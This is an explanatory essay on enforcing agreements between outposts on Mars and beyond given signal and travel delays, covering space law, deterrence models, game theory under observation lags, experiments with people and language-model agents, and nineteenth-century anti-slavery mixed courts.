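# Enforcing agreements across interplanetary distances with automated local enforcement

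## Distances, delays and the law that applies now

Interplanetary enforcement is the problem of making the parties to an agreement keep it when some of them operate on another world. On Earth, a court or an inspector can usually reach a party within hours or days of a breach. An outpost, meaning any crewed or robotic installation too far away for live control from Earth, is harder to reach. A signal to Mars takes minutes and a ship takes months. Farther out, signals take hours and ships take years. One proposed answer, not yet built anywhere off Earth, is automated local enforcement, in which machines at the outpost would detect breaches and act on them without asking Earth first.

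### Two companies and one ice deposit

Suppose that two companies, one from the United States and one from Luxembourg, run outposts a few kilometres apart on Mars, above the same buried ice. According to NASA's *Mars Lithograph*, the Phoenix lander touched such ice in the Martian arctic in 2008. Both companies need the ice for drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. They agree that each may take 500 tonnes a year and that neither will drill within 200 metres of the other's wells. In the second year the Luxembourg company starts pumping more than its share.

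Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, expect a setting similar to this one, in which several settlements under different owners each pursue their own advantage but have to share the planet's resources. They argue that the environment will force even rivals to cooperate on what they call the survival layer, the technical standards needed for immediate safety, such as a common distress channel. That is plausible for distress channels, but an annual ice quota looks more like part of their second, "operational" layer of economic and political dealings, where cheating need not endanger the cheater's own life.

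Enforcing the quota takes four steps: detect, decide, act and review. Detecting the breach requires a measurement that both sides can trust, such as a reading from a flow meter on the pump or a record of the power the pump draws. For this, Earth depends almost entirely on data that instruments at Mars transmit. In December 2025 NASA lost contact with MAVEN, one of its Mars orbiters, and the Curiosity rover team twice pointed the rover's camera at MAVEN's expected orbit without finding it. Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*, reported that NASA thought recovery very unlikely. A drilling site is easier to find than a silent orbiter because it stays in one place, and other orbiters can photograph it, but their photographs can't show how many tonnes have gone through a pipe.

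Deciding requires somebody with authority to compare the facts with the agreement's terms. A reading of 520 tonnes could mean cheating, a faulty meter, or a burst tank that the agreement treats as an emergency. Acting means doing something that changes the offender's position, such as closing a valve, keeping a deposit, withdrawing a licence or sending people. Review comes afterwards, when somebody checks whether the decision was right and, if it was wrong, reverses it or pays compensation.

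Response time is the time from the start of a breach to the first effective action against it. It covers the first three steps but not review. If the decision is made on Earth, the evidence has to travel there and the order has to travel back.

### Signals and ships

Two delays of very different lengths matter. Light delay is the time a radio or laser signal takes to travel one way between two places. Force delay is the time until people or equipment sent from Earth can act at the outpost, including any wait for a launch window. The travel times below are one part of force delay.

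| Destination | One-way light delay | Typical travel time from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.3 seconds | about 3 days (Apollo 11) |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 12 months, occasionally 4 |
| Main asteroid belt | about 9 to 36 minutes | nearly 4 years (Dawn, to the asteroid Vesta) |
| Jupiter | about 33 to 54 minutes | about 5½ years (Europa Clipper) |
| Saturn | about 66 to 92 minutes | nearly 7 years (Cassini) |
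| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | about 4.2 years | roughly 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe |

The delays for the planets and the belt are their smallest and largest distances from Earth divided by the speed of light. Published figures for Mars differ slightly. *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (Puente and Puente, 2025) gives 3 to 22 minutes, while *IP in Deep Space* (Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks, 2026), a working draft for the body that sets the internet's technical standards, gives 4 to 24. The 24-minute maximum must be rounded up, since Mars is never more than about 401 million kilometres from Earth and light covers that distance in 22.3 minutes.

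Travel times are less fixed than the delays, because they depend on the rocket and the route. Europa Clipper left Earth in October 2024 and should enter orbit around Jupiter in April 2030, according to *NASA Updates Coverage for Europa Clipper Following Hurricane Milton* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2024). The New Horizons probe reached Jupiter in 13 months, but it flew past without stopping. Anyone who goes to enforce an agreement has to stop on arrival, and braking takes fuel or time.

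A real exchange also takes longer than the light delay. Data from the surface of Mars now generally goes through orbiters, and messages wait until the next one passes overhead. In an example by Blanchet and colleagues with one pass every six hours, the longest round trip is 48 minutes of travel plus six hours of waiting. Times vary more in practice. Over three months in 2024, calculated round trips for the various pairs of orbiter and rover ranged from 30 minutes to 170 hours. Almost all of the 170 hours is due to a shortage of relays, which a proper constellation of satellites around Mars would fix, but nothing can remove the one-way light delay of 3 to 22 minutes.

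Sending evidence may also strain the link more than sending orders. Earth can send commands directly to a rover on the surface, though only at a very low data rate. An order to close a valve would fit into a short message, but a year of meter logs and camera footage would take far more data.

### Launch windows and the gap behind the Sun

Earth goes around the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth laps Mars every 1 ÷ (1/365 − 1/687) days, which is about 780 days, or 26 months. Once in each lap, the planets line up so that a ship can travel to Mars on the least fuel. JPL's *Mars in a Minute* gives an estimated travel time of seven or eight months. One such launch window falls in the last months of 2026 and the next around the end of 2028.

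A spacecraft can launch outside a window if it has enough fuel and time, though Astronomy (2018) warned that doing so can greatly lengthen the voyage. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, a study by McBrayer, Chai and Judd from NASA's Langley Research Center, compared two kinds of crewed trip. On the one that uses less energy, the crew travels for 6 to 12 months and then waits at Mars for 300 to 600 days until the planets line up for the return. On the other, the crew starts home after only 30 to 50 days, but the trip needs much more energy and the outward journey is no quicker. An inspector sent from Earth to look at an ice pump would therefore be away for most of two years at least, and quite possibly three.

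The same 26-month cycle produces a break in communication. When Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction, the hot, electrically charged gas around the Sun garbles signals between the two planets. Before the conjunction of November 2023, NASA said it would send no commands to its Mars craft for two weeks because a corrupted command could make a spacecraft behave unexpectedly. In the most recent conjunction, NASA had no contact with any Mars mission from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026. The next conjunction falls around March 2028. Anyone, including a party thinking of breaking an agreement, can calculate the dates years ahead.

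The length of the gap depends on the equipment. McBrayer and colleagues calculated the number of days that Mars spends within a given angle of the Sun, averaged over eight conjunctions between 2034 and 2049. A link that fails when the angle shrinks to 1 degree would be down for about 3 days, one that fails at 2 degrees for about 12, and one that fails at 3 degrees for about 20. Higher radio frequencies tolerate smaller angles. A relay spacecraft sharing Earth's orbit around the Sun, 60 degrees ahead of the planet or behind it, could close the gap by passing signals around the Sun, which would add about five minutes each way. No such relay is in place, so the two-week gap remains for now, though paying for better equipment could shorten or end it.

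During a conjunction, Mars loses contact with Earth, but links at Mars keep working. The two ice companies could still talk to each other, read each other's meters and operate their own pumps.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The main law is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which has more than a hundred member states, including the United States and Luxembourg. Article II bars any state from claiming territory on another world, so neither company's government can own the ground above the ice. The United States and Luxembourg have laws that let a company own what it mines, but other governments doubt that the treaty allows this.

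Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for what its nationals do in space. A private operator needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. Luxembourg would therefore have to license its company's outpost and supervise it for as long as it runs. The treaty does not define "continuing". If the word means watching without interruption, Luxembourg fails in its duty for about two weeks at every conjunction. If it means only that the duty never lapses, regular reports and licence conditions might be enough, however late the reports arrive. On either reading, supervision requires a government that can find out what its operator is doing and make it stop.

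Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the object and its crew, whether in orbit or on another planet. Luxembourg could order its company to shut down the pump, and its courts could punish the company for refusing. The United States has no such power over the pump, though it can complain to Luxembourg. Jurisdiction is a legal right that does not weaken with distance, but the treaty presupposes that the state has some means of exercising it.

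Article XII comes closest to a right of inspection. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on other celestial bodies to representatives of other member states, on a basis of reciprocity and with "reasonable advance notice". The right belongs to states, so the American company cannot invoke it alone. Using it also depends on a representative being able to get there. A launch from Earth would reveal the visit months in advance. However, the article does not require representatives to come from Earth, so the United States could perhaps appoint one of the American company's own crew, a few kilometres from the pump. The article does not specify what a representative who finds a breach may do beyond reporting it.

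Two further articles deal with harm. Article IX lets a state request consultation if it believes another's planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference with its own, but has no provision for failed talks. Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage that its space object does to another state or that state's companies. The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a commission to hear such claims, but its award is binding only if the states have agreed to that. It is doubtful that taking too much ice from a common deposit counts as "damage".

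The treaty sets up no court, inspectorate or police force. Member states enforce it themselves, each acting on its own operators and pressing the others through diplomacy. This is still the case as of December 2026. The 1967 text has not been amended, and the Artemis Accords, which the United States and its partners have been signing since 2020, set out principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies but are not legally binding.

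Some writers think this arrangement will not survive the distances. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* points out that the space treaties largely assume that decisions and judgments will still be made on Earth, and predicts that jurisdiction will "decay with distance" once the facts change before replies can arrive. This confuses the right to enforce with the ability to do so. It also treats all breaches alike, though some unfold in minutes and others over years. SpaceX goes further in the terms of service for its Starlink internet business, under which customers accept that no government on Earth has authority over activities on Mars. A contract between a company and its customers cannot release the United States from its duties under Articles VI and VIII. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra start from the more orthodox view that everyone who operates on Mars will remain under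 the jurisdiction of some existing state.

### Terms for enforcement on the spot

A local enforcer is a system at the outpost with authority to detect breaches and act on them without asking Earth first. For the ice deposit, it could be a sealed controller that reads both companies' flow meters and can close either company's valve. Its ruleset is the set of machine-readable rules it applies, which here are the 500 tonnes, the 200 metres and any emergency exceptions the companies have written in.

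Instead of closing a valve, the system could penalize a company by taking its bond, an asset that the company deposits in advance and forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Or each pump could run on an expiring authorization, which is permission to operate that lapses unless a signed message (one carrying cryptographic proof of who sent it) renews it. The designers then have to decide what the pump does when it loses its authorization or its link to Earth, as it will lose the link at the next conjunction. A fail-closed pump stops, which can kill people if it supplies a crew's drinking water. A fail-open pump keeps working, so a company that breaks the agreement can keep its pump running by unplugging the antenna.

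A controller can also act against a party that has not broken the agreement, which is called wrongful enforcement. This happens if, for example, a meter drifts and the controller shuts off a company that has stayed within its quota. People on Earth may review the case, but if their review can arrive only after the decision has taken effect, it is a late review. If the two companies come to rely on a controller that nobody can reprogram or safely switch off, the result is lock-in, a situation that has become practically impossible to change.

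## When a response from Earth comes too late to stop or deter a breach

A local controller can cut off a crew's water by mistake, so it is worth having only where a slower authority on Earth would fail. That authority can enforce an agreement by stopping a breach before it is complete, or by deterring it with a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. Stopping a breach may require action within minutes, but a penalty can still deter even if it comes years later.

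### Stopping a breach before it is complete

The response time depends on what it takes to stop the offender:

- If a remote command is enough, it is detection + light delay + decision + light delay.
- If people or equipment have to travel, it is detection + light delay + decision + force delay.

An authority on Earth can prevent a breach only if this total is shorter than the time from the breach's first step to the point when stopping it would no longer help. The four cases below use the real delays for Mars, but the times for detection, decision and the breach itself are mostly assumptions.

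Suppose the two ice companies draw water from one storage tank, and the Luxembourg company closes the valve that feeds its American neighbour. A pressure sensor registers the drop within a minute, and officials on Earth take 30 minutes to decide. Their order to reopen the valve arrives after 1 + 3 + 30 + 3 = 37 minutes with Mars at its closest, and after 1 + 22 + 30 + 22 = 75 minutes with Mars at its farthest. The valve closes in seconds, so officials can't keep it open, but they can prevent the harm if the American crew has more than 75 minutes of water in its own tanks, as almost any outpost would. The reserve must cover about three weeks to outlast a solar conjunction, but a tank of that size is still easier to build than a machine that judges disputes. An air line with 20 minutes of reserve would run out before the order arrived, even with Mars at its closest.

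The decision may take longer than half an hour. NASA (2025) counts 33 incidents on the International Space Station that needed urgent diagnosis, so a closed valve could well be a fault, and officials would want to check before accusing anyone. The order also works only if the valve responds to commands from Earth. If the company has disconnected the receiver, somebody has to reopen the valve by hand, and the response time rises from minutes to months unless the American crew can walk over.

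The second case is an operator who deliberately steers a spacecraft toward a collision. Mars orbiters already have a procedure for accidental close approaches. The two flight teams negotiate, and if they can't agree, the manager of NASA's Mars Program Office decides (NASA, 2022). The procedure relies on days of warning. According to NASA JPL's *Traffic Around Mars Gets Busy*, controllers prepare avoidance commands early but send them only if a forecast a day or two ahead of the approach still shows a hazard, such as a predicted gap of about 100 metres.

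An operator who wanted a collision would leave much less time. A craft in low Mars orbit circles the planet in about two hours, and an engine burn on one side of the orbit shifts the path most on the other side, so the last burn could come only an hour before impact. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the round-trip signal delay takes up 44 of those 60 minutes, leaving 16 to notice the burn, decide what to do and move the target. People on Earth might not notice the burn at all. There is no space surveillance network at other planets, as NASA's *Multimission Automated Deepspace Conjunction Assessment Process (MADCAP)* explains, so operators can only compare the predicted paths they share with each other, and a hostile operator would share a false path or none.

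Suppose the agreement bans a type of plant, such as one that makes fuel for nuclear weapons, and one party secretly builds one over three years. Orbiters photograph the site, and analysts recognize it after six months. Governments take another three months to decide what to do. If an order from Earth is enough to stop the work, the response time is nine months, leaving more than two years to spare. If the builders ignore the order, governments have to send a ship. It waits up to 26 months for a launch window and then travels for 6 to 12 months, so the response time is 15 to 47 months. Builders who know the launch calendar can start just after a window has closed. The force delay alone can then reach 38 months, so even instant detection would not guarantee that a ship arrives before the plant is finished.

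The last case is the launch of a probe that nobody can call back. An agreement might ban sending unsterilized probes to Jupiter's moon Europa, to keep microbes from Earth out of its ocean. A rocket leaving Mars would be out of reach within minutes, well before any order could arrive from Earth. But the operator must first assemble and fuel the rocket, which takes months. If the agreement bans these preparations as well as the launch, the breach starts months earlier and Earth has time to respond, provided somebody can see them.

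| Breach | Time before it is too late | Response time from Earth | Can Earth prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a shared valve | As long as the victim's reserves last | 37 to 75 minutes, plus up to about 18 days in a conjunction | Yes, with enough reserves and a valve that obeys |
| Steering a craft into another | About an hour after the last burn | 6 to 44 minutes of signal travel, plus detection and decision | Not if the operator hides the burn |
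| Secretly building a banned plant | 36 months | 9 months by order, 15 to 47 months by ship | Yes by order; by ship, only in some years |
| Launching a probe that nobody can recall | Minutes, or months if preparations count | 37 to 75 minutes by order | Only before launch |

Light delay decides the outcome only in the fast cases. For the plant, a 22-minute delay is negligible compared with the months people take to detect a breach and decide how to respond, and the timing of launch windows matters far more.

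### How late a penalty can come

Courts on Earth usually make the offender pay after a breach of contract rather than stop the breach while it is happening, and the prospect of paying keeps most parties honest. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator who does not also fear consequences that outweigh the gains. A delay in the response from Earth weakens those consequences.

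Suppose that a cheater gains *g* per year until punishment begins at time *T*, and from then on loses *l* per year for good. Both amounts are differences from what the cheater would have earned by keeping the agreement. With a discount rate *r*, a sum due in *t* years is worth exp(−*rt*) of its face value today. The gains before *T* are then worth *g*(1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r* today, and the losses after *T* are worth *l* exp(−*rT*)/*r*. Cheating does not pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains:

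*l* exp(−*rT*) ≥ *g*(1 − exp(−*rT*))

Collecting the exponential terms gives exp(−*rT*) ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*). Taking logarithms then gives the longest delay that still deters:

*T* ≤ ln(1 + *l*/*g*)/*r*

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a penalty as large as the gain (*l* = *g*) can deter cheating if it starts within 6.9 years after the cheating begins. A penalty a tenth as large (*l* = 0.1*g*) must start within about 11 months. If the authority only makes the cheater obey the agreement again, *l* and the permitted delay are both zero, because the cheater keeps what it gained before the authority acted.

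The ice quota passes this test easily. Suppose officials learn of the excess pumping from meter logs after a year, a court takes another year, and the penalty then requires a ship that needs the full 38 months to arrive. *T* is about 5.2 years, and the penalty must cost the company at least 68% of what it gains by cheating. But the company has assets, shareholders and a licence on Earth. A court in Luxembourg could act against these without sending anybody to Mars, which would reduce *T* to two years and the minimum penalty to 22% of the gain.

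The same reasoning holds farther out. A ship to Saturn takes nearly seven years, which uses up the whole 6.9-year allowance for a penalty equal to the gain. For a penalty that takes effect on Earth, the distance adds less than two hours. (Between stars, no penalty that depends on sending a ship at today's speeds deters anybody.)

So far the cheater is certain to be caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, the cheater faces the penalty from time *T* with probability *p* and otherwise goes on gaining *g* forever. The expected value of cheating is then *g*/*r* − *p*(*g* + *l*) exp(−*rT*)/*r*, and it is zero or less if

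exp(−*rT*) ≥ *g*/(*p*(*g* + *l*))

If *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), the right-hand side is greater than 1 and no delay is short enough to deter cheating. If the penalty equals the gain, an authority that catches fewer than half of all cheaters can't deter cheating even with instant punishment. The table gives the longest delay that still deters cheating at a 10% discount rate.

| Yearly penalty compared with yearly gain | Detection certain | 80% chance of detection |
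|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 months | Never deters |
| Half | 4.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Equal | 6.9 years | 4.7 years |
| Three times | 13.9 years | 11.6 years |
| Ten times | 24.0 years | 21.7 years |

With the 5.2-year delay and a penalty equal to the gain, the chance of detection must be at least 84% to deter a breach of the ice quota. A reliable meter on the pump may therefore deter breaches more effectively than a faster ship.

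These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. For a penalty equal to the gain, the allowable delay grows from 6.9 to 23 years at a rate of 3% a year and shrinks to 2.3 years at 30%, which might apply to a company close to bankruptcy. The figures also assume that the penalty is a permanent loss. A single fine can replace it, but after a delay of 5.2 years the fine would have to equal almost seven years of illicit gains, and the company must still be able to pay it, which a bond would ensure.

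Politics can also weaken sanctions. Roberts (2001), revisiting Ikle's argument four decades later, notes that Ikle expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to be hard to sustain. The injured party may have other policies it values more than countering "an accomplished evasion". After five years the extra ice is gone, and a government may prefer a working mine to a closed one. A cheater who expects this will treat *l* as small, whatever the agreement's terms.

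### When the cheater can escape the penalty

The formula also assumes that the cheater is as easy to punish at time *T* as on the first day, but the cheater may use the delay to become harder to punish. If Earth's only penalty is to stop sending food and spare parts, an outpost that learns to make its own within three years can ignore the threat from then on. The penalty must therefore start within those three years, even if the formula allows 6.9. Raising *l* does not help, because Earth can't impose the loss after that.

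Immunity can also come gradually. If the loss Earth can impose starts equal to the gain but shrinks by a quarter each year, the permitted delay at a 10% discount rate falls from 6.9 years to about 3.3. The longer the authority waits, the more the cheater collects and the weaker the penalty gets.

A party that breaches an agreement by building a plant to make weapons fuel may become immune to punishment by anyone, whereas excess ice does little to protect a company from a court in Luxembourg. Authorities have to stop a breach like the plant before it is complete, so it is a problem of prevention even though it takes years.

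### Cooperation when news travels slowly

The ice companies can also punish each other. If one pumps too much, the other can do the same, without a court or ship. Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of future defection can keep them cooperating. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the least the other players could hold it to. Patience means a high discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit received next period. A discount rate of 10% a year corresponds to a yearly δ of about 0.905.

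Most folk theorems assume that players see each other's moves immediately. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) drops this assumption. In its simplest case, news of a move always arrives within *K* periods. The paper divides the game into *K* + 1 "threads", and players respond only to earlier moves in the same thread. If players move monthly and news takes at most two months, there are three threads, one of which consists of the moves made in January, April, July and October. By April everyone has seen what happened in January, so each thread works like a game without delay.

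The rounds of a thread lie *K* + 1 periods apart, so the effective discount factor drops from δ to δ^(*K*+1). Cooperation therefore requires more patient players than it would without a delay. Suppose that each player earns 3 while both cooperate, that a cheater earns 4 until the other notices, and that both earn 1 from then on. Cheating gains 1 per period at first and loses 2 per period later, so cooperation requires δ^(*K*+1) ≥ 1/3. This is the deterrence condition again, with *g*/(*g* + *l*) equal to 1/3. The lowest sufficient δ is 0.33 without a delay, 0.58 with a delay of one period and 0.92 with a delay of twelve, and it approaches 1 as the delay grows.

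Cooperation is easier to sustain despite delay when a witness on the spot sees the breach at once. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma with three players and the same payoffs of 3, 4 and 1. One player sees both of the others immediately, but those two see each other one period late. When one of them cheats, the witness defects in the next period, and the cheater's payoff falls from 4 to 2, then to 1 once the third player finds out. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.414, only slightly above the 0.33 needed without any delay. As long as at least one player sees each cheater immediately, the requirement stays below one half however long the others wait for news. The delay still rules out cooperation among some less patient players, such as those with a δ of 0.35, who could cooperate if everyone observed cheating instantly.

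On Mars, a neighbouring company a few kilometres away could witness a breach and retaliate within hours, whatever happens on Earth. But if both companies drain the deposit, both are worse off, and the threat of retaliation protects the quota only while neither company carries it out.

News may also arrive at an unpredictable time, or never. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that cooperation can survive this too, under narrower conditions. With two players, what each sees must be almost free of error, and the chance that news never arrives must be small. With more players, their proof lets the players tell each other what they have seen. Besides a small chance of missing news, it requires that when one player has heard nothing for a long time, somebody else probably has. The players' messages must arrive instantly or within a fixed limit, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds without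 such a limit. Mars mostly meets the fixed limit, since even a conjunction ends on a known date, but an excess that no meter ever records is harder to deal with.

Every observation in the model also carries a reliable date, so meter logs from Mars would need dates that the company can't alter. The theorems show only that sufficiently patient players can cooperate. Real players may not be patient enough, and even patient ones could settle on mutual defection instead.

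A more serious gap is that players in these repeated games face the same choices and payoffs in every round, so a cheater can never become immune to punishment. *Games with Delays* (Berwanger and van den Bogaard, 2015) extends the threads to games in which moves change the situation. Each player keeps a set of imaginary games without delay and uses whichever one matches the current situation and is up to date. The method works if players care about their average payoff over an endless future. It does not work for players who discount future payoffs, because the game may take any length of time to return to a given situation, and a promise tied to that return may be fulfilled too late to matter. The proof therefore does not cover outposts that discount the future and change as they grow.

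The future may also be too short. Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, studied two players who each have an agent at *n* locations. The locations play one prisoner's dilemma each, in random order, and an agent that sees a defection sends an alarm that reaches every other location within τ rounds. With *b* for the cheater's payoff, *c* for cooperation and *a* for mutual defection, full cooperation is sustainable if

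*b* ≤ *c* + (*c* − *a*)(*n* − τ)(*n* − τ − 1)/((2*n* − τ)(τ + 1))

With 20 locations and payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the condition holds for alarms that take up to seven rounds and fails from eight onwards. When the delay is almost as long as the game, the fraction drops to zero and the condition becomes *b* ≤ *c*, which is impossible because cheating always yields more in a single round. A mining company that plans to leave Mars in two years is in this position if the penalty takes three years to arrive and can reach it only at the mine. A penalty that can still be imposed on the company on Earth avoids the problem.

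### Experiments with people and with language models

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction speed affects cooperation between people. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner. Players earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 or 8 for mutual defection, depending on the game. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18, and the cooperator got nothing. Some groups could switch between cooperation and defection whenever they liked. Others chose in eight equal steps and saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step. The remaining groups made a single choice for the whole minute.

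The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% for players who could switch freely, 25% for those who chose in eight steps, and zero for those who chose only once. Players who could switch freely answered a defection after a median of 0.62 seconds, which left the cheater almost nothing to gain. They typically cooperated from within a few seconds of the start until the last few seconds, when too little time remained for retaliation to hurt. Raising the rewards for cheating or for mutual defection made little difference to these players, but it cut the median from 75% to zero for players with eight steps.

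In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the steps grew longer. It came close to the free-switching level with one-second steps, but players never established it with two or four steps. Their model of nearly optimal play predicts this pattern. For the payoffs in these sessions (18 for cheating and 4 for mutual defection), the predicted cooperation rate is 1 − 4.24τ, where τ is the reaction time as a share of the whole game, so it reaches zero when a reaction takes about 24% of the game.

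If that ratio carried over to a ten-year agreement on Mars, a light delay of 22 minutes would be about four millionths of the term and would hardly matter. A ship that takes 38 months would use up 32%, too much for the threat of the ship alone to sustain cooperation. The comparison is rough because the students played for cents and could punish defection only by defecting themselves, while a court can impose a penalty many times the gain. Dividing the minute into steps also made players wait longer both for news and for a chance to change their own choice, whereas an ice company that learns of a breach late can still close its own valve at any moment.

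In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) ran a similar game with AI agents built on two language models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Two copies of the same model played each other for 60 simulated seconds, each choosing an action every second. A choice took effect, and became visible to the opponent, only after a fixed delay of 0 to 20 seconds. Each agent's instructions were to maximize its own reward, and they mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it.

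The agents exploited the delay anyway. With delays of 5 or 10 seconds, mutual cooperation dropped well below its level without a delay, and one agent cheated a cooperating partner more often. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and defected again. Cooperation partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds, making the graph of cooperation against delay U-shaped. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents' habit of answering defection with defection. They argue that moderate delays tempt both sides to cheat and leave time for long chains of retaliation, which become rarer with long delays. They reproduced the U shape with a simple program that usually copied the opponent's last move and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay.

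The experiment is too limited to show that a longer delay can help an agreement on Mars. Each condition had only ten trials, and every agent had the same personality, with high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. The researchers note that the agreeable agents often went back to cooperating soon after a defection. The trials were also short. With a 20-second delay, a defection in the first second takes effect at about 21 seconds and the retaliation at about 41, and a counter-retaliation would come just after the game has ended. The recovery may therefore have occurred only because the trials ended before further retaliation could take effect. The drop at moderate delays is easier to believe because it agrees with the results from people.

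### Which breaches need a local enforcer

A local enforcer is necessary where Earth can neither prevent a breach nor deter it. A company at Mars can close its neighbour's valve before any order from Earth arrives, but it has good reason not to if it would lose its licence and its assets on Earth. Deterrence stops working when the threat of these losses no longer matters to the people involved, for example because the company is about to fail or because they expect nobody to find out. If the harm is also quick and permanent, an enforcer at Mars has to act within minutes.

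Even then, the machine may not need power over the offender. A larger reserve tank protects a crew from a closed valve, and a spacecraft that can detect and dodge threats by itself does not need to control the craft that threatens it. But nobody can undo the probe's launch, so if the preparations are easy to hide, a lock on the rocket that opens only with permission may be the one reliable safeguard.

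The banned plant is a slow breach, but it may also need local enforcement, because Earth might no longer be able to punish its owner by the time a ship arrives. Inspectors already living on Mars could respond instead, or a machine could cut the plant's power, but both options depend on finding the site early.

The ice quota can be enforced from Earth without a local enforcer, because a breach takes years, the company has plenty to lose on Earth, and a conjunction adds less than three weeks to a response delay that can safely run to years. Enforcement does require a meter that the company can't falsify, but people on Earth can decide what to do with the readings.

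## How distant treaties were enforced before the telegraph

Where a response from Earth would come too late, the parties to an agreement could authorize people at the outpost, rather than a machine, to act. Governments tried something close to this in the nineteenth century. From 1817 Britain signed treaties with Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands and later other states to suppress the slave trade. Under these treaties naval officers seized suspected slave ships far from home, and judges in distant ports decided their fate. News of a case reached the governments only by sea.

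Each of these "mixed courts" had judges from two states. The first opened in 1819. According to *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008), nearly 80,000 people gained their freedom through these courts, which heard over 600 cases in all. The courts at Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone, heard more than 500 of the cases. Others sat in Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname, and later in Luanda, Cape Town and a few other ports.

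### From the search to the sentence

In peacetime a warship had no general right to stop another country's merchant ships, so each treaty had to create one. Naval officers carrying special instructions could board a merchant ship of either state if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that it held slaves. The right was mutual, but British ships made the vast majority of captures. Yet before 1840 Britain never had more than eight ships along the whole West African coast, as Bethell (1966) notes in *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*.

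An officer who found slaves on a ship put a small crew aboard to sail it to a port with a court. Some of the captives almost always died before the judges ruled. In the second half of 1838, ten Portuguese ships came before the court at Freetown, and between 2 and 31 people had died on each.

Each state appointed a judge and an arbitrator. A registrar asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions and passed the written answers to the two judges, who then heard a representative of each side. The treaties allowed 20 days for a case, but the courts took anything from a few days to several months.

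If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of the two arbitrators, whose vote settled the case. At the British-Brazilian court in Freetown, British and Brazilian judges sat together in 28 cases and disagreed in ten, with the British judge always voting to condemn the ship. In all ten, the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country, so the draw decided the outcome.

If the two ice companies on Mars copied this rule, each would have an even chance of winning any dispute that split the judges along company lines. By the formula in the previous section, a penalty equal to the cheater's gain could then deter cheating only if imposed instantly. A penalty three times the gain would still deter cheating after a delay of up to 6.9 years. A court that often splits therefore needs heavier penalties than one whose judges usually agree.

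British judges decided the other 81 of that court's 109 cases alone. Tropical disease killed many European officials, and Britain replaced its own promptly while other governments often did not. At one point Brazil had no representative from July 1838 to October 1841. The governments agreed that a court should carry on with whoever was present, so a state that left its seat empty lost its vote. A new judge sent from Earth to Mars might take years to arrive, but a government could fill the seat sooner by appointing somebody already at the outpost by radio, much as the governor of Sierra Leone sometimes stood in for a dead judge.

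No higher court could hear an appeal. If the judges condemned a ship, officials auctioned it, the two governments split the proceeds, and the captors usually received a large share as prize money. The captives got certificates of freedom. If the judges found the seizure wrongful, they let the ship sail on with its captives. They could also order the captor to compensate the owner, but did not always do so. They had no power to punish the crew.

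| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released |
|---|---|---|
| Freetown | 484 | 29 |
| Havana | 48 | 7 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 |

Release rates differed sharply between ports. Martinez calculated from a database of slave voyages that the court in Freetown released about 6% of the ships it judged, while the court in Rio released 36%. Differences between the cases may explain some of the gap, but so may differences between the judges. The judges Portugal sent to Luanda in 1844 and 1845 were notorious for taking part in the slave trade.

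*Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1839*, by the British commissioners at Freetown (Macaulay and Doherty, 1839), lists 62 cases involving 61 ships that year. The courts restored two of the ships to their owners and condemned the rest. One of the two, the schooner *Merced*, came before the judges again later in the year, and they condemned it.

### Judging a ship by its equipment

Under the first treaties, a court could condemn a ship only if it had slaves on board when the navy stopped it. A ship sailing to Africa with a hold full of shackles could not be condemned. Amendments in 1822 and 1823 let courts also condemn ships that had carried slaves earlier in the same voyage. In those cases the judges considered papers, witness testimony and even the smell of the hold.

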